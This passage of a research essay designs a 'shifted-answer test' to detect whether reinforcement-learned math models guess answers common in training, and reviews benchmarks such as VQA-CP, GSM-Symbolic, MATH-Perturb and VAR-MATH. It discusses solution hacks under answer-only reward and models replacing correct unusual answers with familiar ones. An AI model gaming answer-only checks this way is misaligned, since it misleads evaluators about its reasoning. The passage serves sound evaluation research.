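There is also no agreed standard for what counts as a complete solution. In the *SKYLENAGE Technical Report*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask whether cos A + cos B + cos C can equal 1.4865 in a triangle with angles A, B and C. They criticize models for answering yes after showing only that the sum is at most 3/2, since an upper bound does not prove that the sum can take a particular lower value. Their own printed solution stops at the same point. A complete solution could add that the sum is 3/2 for an equilateral triangle, approaches 1 as the triangle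 flattens, and varies continuously in between, so it equals 1.4865 for some triangle.

### From bad solutions to their cause

An audit judges the written argument but, unlike the truncation experiments, does not test whether that argument produced the answer. A high rate of bad solutions also does not show that answer-only reward caused them. Petrov and colleagues give one suggestive example. An olympiad problem asked for all positive integers k with a certain property. The reasoning model QwQ correctly found that every even number has the property, but then put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the finished model's behaviour.

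Ren and colleagues conjecture that answer-only reward encourages solution hacks, but they did not test this, and their comparison of successive models does not settle it. On a shared set of problems, the flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8. The developers changed many things between versions, so these changes cannot be attributed to the reward. Wen and colleagues' training run is a closer test because it follows one model, and the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose during training. But they had no comparison run with a reward that also checked the reasoning, so we cannot tell how many of the remaining flawed solutions such a reward would have prevented.

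## How to build and read a shifted-answer test

A shifted-answer test measures how much reward a policy would lose if the likely answers stopped being correct. An audit can find a bad solution, but it does not measure that loss. The test gives a trained policy new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those it trained on, but with answers that were rare in training. A policy that works out its answers should do about as well as before, while one that relies on common answers should do worse.

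### Three sets of problems

A lower score on new problems could also mean that the policy had memorised the old ones. To separate memory from guessing, the test needs three sets:

- Set A contains existing problems that resemble the training data, such as MATH-500 for a policy trained on MATH.
- Set B contains newly written problems whose answers follow the same distribution as those in set A.
- Set C contains newly written problems whose answers follow a different distribution.

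The policy may have seen the problems in set A but not those in set B, so accuracy on A minus accuracy on B estimates memorisation. Guessing an answer such as 2 is fairly often correct on set B but rarely on set C, so B minus C estimates reliance on the answer prior. This design combines parts that each have precedents, but none of the studies described below uses all three sets.

GSM1k, a collection of 1,205 problems written to imitate GSM8K, is a good guide to building set B. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) explain how they made it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended solution, and a problem stayed only if the two answers agreed. The new problems tended to have slightly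 larger answers than GSM8K's, so Zhang, Da and colleagues discarded some until the answer sizes matched.

They also checked that the two collections were equally hard. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

Set B needs a closer match than this, because two sets can have equally large answers but very different numbers of 2s. The match also has to hold within each kind of question.

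The closest precedent for comparing B with C is *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023), which trained small networks to output the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers. About 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, and large GCDs are rare. One test set kept this distribution, like set B, and the other contained each GCD from 1 to 100 about equally often, like set C. To build the second set, Charton chose the answer k first, then picked two integers with no common factor above 1 and multiplied both by k.

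A network that read numbers in base 10 got 84.7% of the natural set right but could correctly predict only 13 of the 100 possible GCDs. A network that used base 31 scored about 61% on the natural set, a score it could have matched by always answering 1.

Researchers also need to know which answers the policy tends to guess, so that set C does not reward those guesses by accident. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model to guess the solution to a cipher before showing it the coded text. In mathematics, researchers could remove the numbers from a question and still ask for an answer. If the policy often answers 37, set C should contain few problems whose answer is 37.

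### From 2 to 37 in the same number of steps

Problems in sets B and C should differ only in their answers. The question about x⁴ + x² = 20 is not a suitable starting point, because its answer could never exceed 4. A more flexible template is:

*A farm has n animals, all of them chickens or rabbits, with 158 legs in total. How many rabbits are there?*

If all the animals were chickens, they would have 2n legs. Each rabbit adds two more, so the number of rabbits is (158 − 2n)/2, or 79 − n. With n = 77 the answer is 2, and with n = 42 it is 37. The steps are the same, both values of n have two digits, and neither 79 − 77 nor 79 − 42 requires borrowing.

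As in Charton's method, a researcher can choose any answer from 0 to 39 first and then set n. They draw the answers for set B from the training distribution and those for set C evenly from values that were rare in training. Each problem in B then has a counterpart in C that differs in one number.

*VAR-MATH* (2025) describes a similar method for making templates from contest problems, which replaces constants with variables that can take only certain values. The constraints matter because a careless change can make a problem impossible. For example, with n = 30, the farm would need 49 rabbits but have only 30 animals in total.

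Even this template is not perfectly balanced, because trial and error is a legitimate method here and it favours small answers. Someone who tries 0 rabbits, then 1, then 2 will reach the first answer much sooner than the second.

### A worked estimate

Suppose that a policy reasons its way to the right answer on half of the problems, so r = 0.5. When it fails to do so, it guesses. Its guesses succeed 10% of the time on set B and never on set C. By the earlier formula for lucky successes, its accuracy is

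- set B: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55%
- set C: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%.

Guesses therefore supply 5 of the 55 points on set B, or 9% of the correct answers. In general, if g_B and g_C are the guess rates on the two sets and r is the same on both,

accuracy on B − accuracy on C = (1 − r)(g_B − g_C).

If some guesses still succeed on set C, the drop understates how much the policy guesses.

The drop is larger on harder problems. If r = 0.05, accuracy falls from 14.5% to 5%, and guesses supply 66% of the correct answers on set B. A test that mixes easy and hard problems could hide this, so it should report the drop at each difficulty level.

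### How many problems the test needs

A drop from 55% to 50% is small enough to occur by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · V / δ².

Here V is the variance of the difference between two scores, one from each set. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If the problems in B and C are unrelated, V is 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.4975, so

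n = 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 problems in each set.

For the harder problems, where accuracy falls from 14.5% to 5%, the same calculation gives only about 150 in each set.

Pairing each problem with its twin reduces the number needed, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. If scores on twins correlate at 0.5, V falls by half and about 780 pairs are enough. This correlation is plausible but not certain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing roughly halves the variance on many benchmarks, but Wang paired two models' answers to the same question, whereas this test pairs one model's answers to two versions of a question.

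In the best case, twins have different outcomes only when a guess succeeds on set B. Then 5% of pairs are right in B and wrong in C, none are the reverse, and the formula gives a sample size of about 150 pairs. McNemar's test suits such data because it uses only the pairs with different outcomes. The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes the test and switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 of these pairs. Seven or eight of the 150 pairs should have different outcomes, and a significant result requires at least six, all in the same direction. Real policies also succeed and fail at random, so 780 pairs is a safer target.

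Sampling several rollouts per problem reduces that randomness. In Wang's measurements on MATH-500, the choice of problems typically accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in a paired comparison, and the rest comes from random variation in the models' answers. If the choice of problems accounts for exactly a fifth, averaging over eight rollouts per problem would reduce the variance to 0.2 + 0.8/8 = 30% of its original value, so the test would need about 235 pairs instead of 780.

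A template can produce thousands of problems, but the results on them are not independent, because a policy that knows the method for the farm problem will probably solve most versions of it. Miller shows that ignoring such groups can make the standard error about a third of its proper size. *SIFT* (2026), a study of whether written reasoning is faithful, includes 14,996 responses made from 750 original items and treats 750 as the limit on its effective sample size. A shifted-answer test should likewise have many templates and calculate its uncertainty from them, not from the individual problems.

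A test that finds no drop does not prove that the policy never guesses. With 780 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a result of zero is still compatible with a real drop of 3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes three precautions from an earlier method for measuring changes in model output. Adapted to this test, they would be:

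- a null test, which compares two halves of set B and should find no difference;
- a positive control, such as a policy deliberately trained to guess 2, which should show a clear drop;
- a limit fixed in advance, such as 2 points, below which the researchers will call a drop negligible.

### Other reasons for a drop

Harder arithmetic could lower the score on set C even if the policy never guesses. Zhang, Da and colleagues matched the sizes of their answers because language models often struggle with larger numbers. Set C's answers can't be matched to set B's if they are larger by design, but researchers can add pairs of problems whose answers are about the same size, with only one of the two answers common in training. For instance, if the answer key contains many 10s and few 13s, the farm template can produce both answers (n = 69 and n = 66). Harder arithmetic would be an unlikely explanation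 for a lower score on the 13s than on the 10s.

Longer answers give the policy more chances to make a mistake in writing them. Comparing 10 with 13 removes this problem too, since both have two digits. Another control is to give the policy a complete solution and ask it only to box the answer. If it copies 37 as reliably as 2, the extra digit is not the cause of lower accuracy on 37.

Checker errors can favour common answers. If a checker accepts any response that contains the correct number, it will often mark a wrong solution as correct when the answer is 2, because a 2 is likely to appear somewhere in the working. This will rarely happen when the answer is 37. The checker should therefore read only the final answer, and people should inspect a sample of its decisions on both sets. Similarly, Zhang, Da and colleagues extracted badly formatted answers by hand for some models, which did not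 change their main findings.

The answer key can also be wrong, especially if someone changes a number without checking that the problem still makes sense. Hosseini and colleagues had two models produce 16 solutions to each altered GSM8K question and removed questions where fewer than four solutions agreed with the expected answer. They also checked the questions by hand and had to modify about a quarter of them. An agreement filter is risky for set C because, if the checking models favour common answers, they will disagree most often with rare ones, and the filter will remove the problems that the test needs. Using a template with a formula for its answer avoids this.

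Unfamiliar wording is easy to control when twins share a template. If the sets contain separately written problems, researchers can reword set B without changing its answers and see whether accuracy falls. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a similar test on physics questions. The test measures how much the probability of the correct answer drops from the original wording to the worst alternative, a drop that would be zero for an ideal solver. A question counts as sensitive if the log-probability drops by at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls to 61% of its original value or lower.

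The hardest case to rule out is a model that solves the problem correctly but then replaces an unusual answer with a more familiar one. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues show a Llama model doing this while decoding a cipher one letter at a time. It correctly wrote the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, then answered with the more common word "infield" instead of "infidel". In a math problem, a policy could similarly derive 37 rabbits, then answer 36 or 40 because those numbers look more natural.

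Searching the wrong responses for a correct result followed by a different final answer would identify many of these cases. Researchers can also instruct the policy not to rely on prior expectations. When Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 49.2% on counting letters, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% on the cipher. If such an instruction closes the gap between B and C, the policy already had the ability to solve the problems.

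An improbable answer can also make a model recheck its work repeatedly. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 used more tokens when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text. A strict limit on response length would therefore cut off more responses on set C, so the limit should be high, and the report should state how many responses reach it.

### Comparison models

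Even a carefully measured drop does not show that reinforcement learning caused it, because models first learn to predict ordinary text, which can also make them less accurate when the right answer is unlikely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this effect even on tasks where probability should not matter, and found evidence of it on several. On one cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

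The policy should therefore take the same test before and after training. If accuracy falls by 3 points from B to C before training and by 5 points afterwards, training accounts for only 2 of those 5 points. If the two measured drops are independent and equally noisy, the difference between them has twice the variance of either one, so detecting a difference of a given size takes twice as many pairs as detecting a single drop of that size.

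A second comparison is with a version of the policy that answers without reasoning, which indicates what the policy can achieve from its prior and from computation it does not write down. This version's score on set B alone is not a guess rate, because direct answers can be reliable. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with high reasoning effort, and two Claude models were always right in both settings. The important measure is how far the direct-answer score falls from B to C. If it is 20% on B and 2% on C, most of the success on B depended on common answers. If it is 20% on both, the correct answers probably came from calculation.

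The best comparison, though the most expensive, is with a version of the model trained with the same templates, number of problems and reward, but with evenly spread answers. This version should also show the drop if large numbers or awkward wording cause it, but the drop should mostly disappear if the answer prior is the cause.

Charton's results suggest that changing the answers can also change what a model learns, which complicates the test. A network that used base 211 got only one GCD right after training on the natural distribution, but 18 after training on a flatter one. When Charton spread the answers evenly, the networks' predictions no longer fully followed the simple rules that had described them before. These were small networks that learned from labelled examples, but a policy trained with rewards could also become better at solving problems once guessing no longer earned rewards.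 The comparison would then measure the total effect of the skewed answers, including any mathematics that the policy failed to learn because guessing was easier.

### Two cheaper checks

Researchers who cannot write new problems can look for signs of guessing on existing benchmarks. One check is to group problems by how common their answers were in training and compare accuracy between the groups. Average accuracy can hide a large difference between groups. If half the answers in a set are 2, a policy that always answers 2 scores 50% overall, but 100% on the problems with that answer and 0% on the rest. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) accounts for this on yes/no questions by reporting the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose answer is yes and one for those whose answer is no.

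Problems with common answers may also be easier. In MATH, answers with few possible values are more frequent at the easier levels, so the comparison should stay within one level and topic. It also helps to check how often the policy is right when it answers 2. Suppose 27 of 1,000 problems have the answer 2, and the policy answers 2 on 60 problems, including 26 of those 27. It gets 96% of the 27 problems right, but only 43% of its 2s are correct. Easy problems would explain the 96%, but not why the policy also answers 2 on 34 problems with other answers.

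The other check looks at wrong answers, and asks whether they fall on common training answers more often than chance predicts. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* turns this idea into a score. For each kind of question and each answer a, it calculates

(1 − P) · σ(f),

where P is the share of the model's a answers that are correct, f is the share of training questions of that kind whose answer is a, and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The overall score is an average of these values. A high score should mean that the model wrongly gives answers that were common in training.

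But the formula gives common answers little extra weight. σ(f) is 0.58 for an answer that makes up 31% of the training data, as 2 did for "how many" questions in one dataset, and 0.50 for an answer that almost never occurs. The score therefore mostly measures how often the model is wrong, and comparing the counts directly would be more informative.

The same policy before training is a better baseline for this comparison than an even spread over all numbers, because ordinary slips often produce small numbers. For example, a solver who forgets a negative root may answer 1 instead of 2. Suppose 20% of the policy's wrong answers before training were among the ten most common training answers. If training did not change that tendency, about 40 of 200 wrong answers should be among them afterwards, give or take 6. If 60 were, the policy would probably have learned to favour those answers.

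Evidence of a prior has to come from the same few wrong answers turning up on many different problems. Wrong answers can cluster on a single problem without a prior, because a plausible mistake, such as misreading a condition, can lead many rollouts to the same answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. With an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem agreed 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Agreement was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

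### Combining the test with truncation

The truncation test cannot distinguish an early guess from unwritten computation, but the shifted-answer test can help. *SIFT* applies both truncation and rewording to the same items, but none of its ten conditions changes the answer distribution. The following table is therefore an inference from how the two tests work, not a published method.

| | Accuracy holds up on set C | Accuracy falls on set C |
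|---|---|---|
| Answer fixed early | Unwritten computation | Guessing from the answer prior |
| Answer fixed late | Working that depends on the written text | A guess after getting stuck, or distrust of a correct result |

Suppose we force the policy to answer the farm problem before it writes anything. If it outputs 2 for both n = 77 and n = 42, it is probably guessing. If it outputs 2 for n = 77 but 37 for n = 42, it must have used the numbers in the question, and it is unlikely to have memorized the answers if the problems are newly written.

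An early answer that fails on set C can also come from a partial calculation rather than a guess. Charton's base-10 network wrote no reasoning and failed on most rare answers, but it still used the numbers in the question. When the correct GCD was 15, it answered 5, because it could test for divisibility by 5 but not by 3. Wrong answers help to distinguish the two explanations, since they change with the numbers in the question if the model is calculating and stay the same if it is guessing.

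When the answer appears late and accuracy holds up, which is the result to hope for, the policy seems to need its written text, and its method does not depend on the answer being common. If accuracy falls, the policy may have tried to solve the problem, become stuck and then guessed, which truncation alone would not reveal. But a policy that solves the problem and then rejects an unusual answer would produce the same result, as would one that makes more mistakes with larger numbers. Reading the responses helps separate these cases, because a derivation of 37 followed by a different answer is easy to tell apart from an explicit guess.

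The table describes groups of problems, not single responses, because one failure on set C could be bad luck. How researchers choose the groups also matters. Suppose a policy solves any version of a problem 60% of the time and never guesses. If researchers select the problems it got right in set B, it scores 100% on those by construction and about 60% on their twins in set C, which looks as if the policy does much worse on set C. To avoid this, researchers need to give each template a second version with a common answer. The policy would score about 60% on that version too, so the fair comparison is between the second version and the twin in set C.

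### Why a pass does not validate the steps

A policy can stay accurate on set C even when its written reasoning is false. Suppose it solves the farm problem by stating that half of the 158 legs, or 79, belong to rabbits, then subtracts the 77 animals and answers 2. The statement is false because two rabbits have only eight legs, but the calculation, 79 − n, gives the right answer for every possible n. The policy would pass the shifted-answer test, and if it needed to write 79 before it could subtract, truncation would show that its answer depended on the text.

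The steps therefore need a separate check. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) generated logic puzzles in language simple enough that a program could translate each sentence of a solution into formal logic and test whether it followed from the earlier ones. They also added distracting sentences so that a model could not guess the answer from surface clues, but they still did not treat a correct answer as proof of a correct derivation.

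Their results with GPT-3 models also show that the verdict depends on how strictly the proofs are checked. Final-answer accuracy did not correlate well with the share of proofs that were correct under the strictest rule, which required every step to be written out, but it correlated better when models were allowed to skip steps. Programs cannot yet translate ordinary mathematical prose as easily, so a shifted-answer test in mathematics would still need people or a model to judge the solutions on both sets.

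## What tests with changed answers have found

The clearest precedent for a shifted-answer test comes from visual question answering, where models tended to answer "2" to questions beginning "How many", regardless of the photograph. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged an existing dataset so that models could no longer score points this way.

### Moving the common answers

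Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP ("Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors") from existing questions. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same correct answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing. Nearly every word in the test questions also appeared in the training questions, so unfamiliar words explain little of any drop in accuracy.

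The table compares the second version, VQA-CP v2, with the usual split of the same dataset, VQA v2. Scores are percentages, and each model was trained separately for each column.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Simple network with question and image | 51.6 | 19.7 |
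| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.7 | 36.3 |

The first row should fall to zero, because no question type has the same correct answer in training and testing. It stays above zero because the people who labelled the images sometimes disagreed.

The results on yes/no questions are the best evidence that the models relied on common answers. The strongest model's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 41.0%. Difficulty alone could reduce accuracy to about 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, but a model scores well below that only if something biases it towards the wrong answer. On questions with numerical answers, the same model fell from 37.5% to 12.0%. On the remaining questions, which have many more possible answers, it fell less, from 51.8% to 40.6%.

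Agrawal and colleagues trained new models for the harder test instead of reusing those in the left column, so the drop does not measure how much the original models guessed. In the new training data, almost every answer to a given type of question might be "no", and a model can do well on such data without using the image. VQA-CP therefore shows what a model can learn from skewed answers, which is also the concern about training on math problems with clustered answers.

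### Remedies that exploited the shift

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model that recognises what is in the image separately from deciding what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, and later methods by other researchers reached 52.0%. But *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that many of these methods exploited the way the test was built, with answers common in training for each question type made rare in testing, and vice versa.

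To demonstrate the problem, they wrote a program that ignores the image and picks answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training. If 90 of 100 training questions of some type had the answer "yes" and 10 had "no", it would answer "no" 90% of the time. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on numerical ones, while the best published methods in their comparison scored 72.8% and 31.1%. On questions held out from the training data, where the common answers were still common, it scored 55.4% and 11.1%.

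Another method blocked an ordinary trained model from giving its top answer to each question. This raised the model's yes/no score on the shifted test from 43.0% to 82.4%, but lowered its score on the held-out questions from 79.5% to 44.1%.

Researchers had missed this trade-off for two reasons. VQA-CP had no validation set, so many of them tuned their methods on the test set itself. They also checked ordinary performance by retraining on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced, so a habit of avoiding common answers did little damage there. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both shifted and unshifted questions, and building future tests with several kinds and degrees of shift.

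A math policy could pass a shifted-answer test by learning to avoid a common answer, such as 2. It would do well on problems with rare answers but badly on new problems with the usual spread of answers. High accuracy on shifted problems is therefore reassuring only if the policy is also accurate on unshifted ones.

### New numbers in grade-school problems

In mathematics, researchers have mostly changed the questions themselves. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. The distribution of answers shifted only slightly, with fewer one- and two-digit answers and more three-digit ones.

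Accuracy fell for most of the 25 models, but by very different amounts. Gemma2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, dropped from 87.0% on the original 100 questions to 79.1% on the new versions. An early 7-billion-parameter Mistral model dropped from 42.0% to 30.5%. GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95.0% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

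Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as support for their view that these models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. They argued that harder arithmetic was not responsible, since 98.3% of the calculations Gemma2-9b-it wrote on the new questions were correct, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But if each solution has four calculations, these rates mean that 6.6% of solutions contain an arithmetic error on the new questions and 4.3% on GSM8K. Arithmetic could then explain up to 2.3 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

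The original score is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 questions, and a score of 87% on a sample of that size has a margin of error of almost 7 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected to Mirzadeh and colleagues treating the original score as exact when they tested whether the drops were significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions. They reply that someone who truly understands a grade-school question should solve every version of it, so variation between versions is itself a sign of weak reasoning.

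Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. They gave each template its own baseline difficulty, then tested whether the new versions changed the odds of a correct answer. Only eight models showed a significant change.

They also found that the numbers in the new questions were larger than in the originals. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

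γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

A question containing 77 and 158 has γ = 1.89 + 2.20 = 4.09. Four of the eight changes were no longer significant after accounting for γ. The model phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it answered in words, but not when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests it struggled with calculation.

A real drop can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 original questions. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that changing the numbers revealed a general failure to reason.

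The single altered questions in Compositional GSM, by Hosseini and colleagues, each differ from the original by only one number, and their answers are close in size to the original answers. Most models scored about the same on both versions. Scores dropped on GSM-Symbolic, which has larger answers, but this contrast doesn't establish that the larger answers caused the drops, because GSM-Symbolic also changed more of each question and answers of similar size are not necessarily equally common.

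Compositional GSM's main test links two questions by using the answer to the first as a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of each set separately should solve about 81% of the linked pairs. Many smaller models scored well below their expected accuracy, although the final answers were no larger than usual. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures to distraction by the extra text and mistakes on the second question. A model can therefore lose accuracy on rewritten problems even when its answer prior is no less useful.

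Current models seem to handle changed numbers in grade-school problems easily. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the rewritten questions, and treats the benchmark as saturated for such models. It focuses mainly on a different finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues, that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when questions included an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average.

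In the new test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the remarks and GPT-5.5 checked whether they were truly irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. With those remarks, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the check, the drop was about as large as in 2024. The test does not concern answer priors, because the remarks leave the correct answer unchanged. But it shows that when rewriting makes a problem ambiguous, the resulting errors can look like failures of reasoning.

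### New numbers and new methods in competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 279 of MATH's hardest problems in two ways. The simple version usually changes the numbers and can still be solved by the original method. The hard version looks similar but needs a different method. Every new answer differs from the original, but the rewriters did not try to produce answers that were rare in training. Scores are percentages.

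| Model | Original | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The hard problems are meant to be harder than the originals, so lower scores on them are not evidence of guessing. The simple problems are more informative, because 164 of the originals came from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. A model that relied on memory should lose more points on the rewritten training problems, while one that relied on common answers should lose points on both sets.

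The results for some models clearly suggest that they had memorised training problems. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training set but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. Llama fell from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rose slightly on the test problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5 to 7 points on both, so memory of the training set cannot fully explain its drop. The test set has only 115 problems, though, so a 7-point drop there is a difference of eight answers.

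Huang and colleagues also counted how often a model's wrong answer to a new problem was the correct answer to the old one. On the hard version, such answers made up 15% of o1-mini's errors and 16% of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's. If these problems have the same answer distribution as MATH's training set, a guesser who ignored the question would match the old answer at most 2.69% of the time, so most of the repeated answers must come from something in the question.

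In one example, the original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The changed version also specifies the order in which they speak and requires the second speaker to sit next to both of the others. The second speaker must then be the middle person, which happens in a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one in its derivation and answered 1/12. It was wrong because it had solved a different problem, not because it favoured 1/12 in general.

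The newest models in this comparison date from December 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how 2026 models would do on the same problems.

### Several versions of each contest problem

*VAR-MATH* describes tests of models trained by reinforcement learning. Part of its motivation was that contest problems often have simple answers, such as 0 or 1, which a model can guess.

One original problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The template replaces each 1 with a number a. The region is four diamonds, each of area 2a², so the answer is 8a². When a is 1, 2 or 3, the answer is 8, 32 or 72. Some other templates have the same answer for any numbers used in them.

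The main results use a strict score, which counts a template as solved only if the model solves all of its versions, of which there are up to five. On this measure, the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC23, a set of US contest problems, and by more on AIME. But the strict score also penalises ordinary inconsistency. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 33% of the time, even if the new numbers did not make the problems harder.

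The average score over all versions is a fairer comparison. The table gives both scores for AMC23, in percent.

| Model | Original | New versions, average | New versions, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

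The models in the first and fifth rows are base models, and the others were trained by reinforcement learning. Among the smaller models, the base model lost the most on average, 14.2 points. Memorization is a likely reason, since Wu and colleagues found that this model could complete many AMC problems word for word.

The last two rows show a model before and after training on DAPO-Math. The base model lost 6.0 points and the trained model lost 6.6. This similarity is only weak evidence against a large increase in guessing, because the 0.6-point difference has an uncertainty of about 6 points, based on the reported variation in the four scores, and because the new answers were not chosen to be rare in DAPO-Math.

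DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger model released in May 2025, solved all the original AMC23 problems and scored 96.4% on the strict measure. A model this accurate fails too rarely for the test to show much about what it does when it cannot solve a problem.

### How much of a drop guessing could explain

On most of these tests, new numbers change the answer, the arithmetic and how familiar the problem is, so a lower score could come from any of the three. In the problem about four diamonds, changing a from 1 to 3 raises the answer from 8 to 72, adds a multiplication and removes any benefit from having seen the original.

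The earlier formula for lucky successes can still set a limit on the role of guessing. Suppose a model reasons its way to the answer equally often on old and new problems, and the whole drop comes from guesses that stop working. If A is its accuracy on the old problems and A′ its accuracy on the new ones, its guesses on the old problems must have succeeded at a rate of at least

(A − A′) / (1 − A′).

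The rate must have been even higher if some guesses still succeed on the new problems.

| Test | Model | Drop (points) | Guess rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | Gemma2-9b-it | 7.9 | 38% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 11.5 | 17% |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | GPT-4o | 5.0 | 13% |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 15% |
| VAR-MATH, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.2 | 18% |
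| VAR-MATH, average | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 6.6 | 46% |

These rates are higher than a policy would get by always answering "2" on MATH's training problems. That answer is correct for 2.69% of all the problems and 11% of those with small-integer answers. A policy that first narrows the possibilities could do better on some problems, but it could hardly guess correctly on 46% of those it cannot solve. Guessing from an answer prior is therefore unlikely to explain most of these drops, though it could contribute. Chance may also explain part of some drops.

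### Splitting existing results by answer

Public data would allow a better check without any new problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues released GSM-Symbolic's templates and generated questions, and GSM8K's 7,473 training problems show which answers are common. Researchers could compare versions of the same template, some with common answers and some with rare ones, while accounting for the size of the numbers. In the analysis by Długosz and colleagues, this would mean adding one term:

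log-odds of a correct answer = template baseline + b·γ + c·log(1 + f),

where f is the number of training problems with the same answer. A positive c would mean that models do better when the answer is common. It would still be only a correlation, since γ covers the numbers in the question but not the difficulty of every calculation. GSM8K is also only part of what these models were trained on.

VAR-MATH's data are also public, and its templates with constant answers could serve as a control, because they change the numbers in the question but leave a guessed or remembered answer correct. If accuracy fell only on templates whose answers change, harder arithmetic would be a less likely cause of the drop. However, there are few templates, and those with constant answers may differ from the others in other ways.

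MATH-Perturb is too small for a detailed split by answer. If its 279 original problems follow the distribution of MATH's training set, only seven or eight have the answer 2, and about 57 have one of the ten most common answers.

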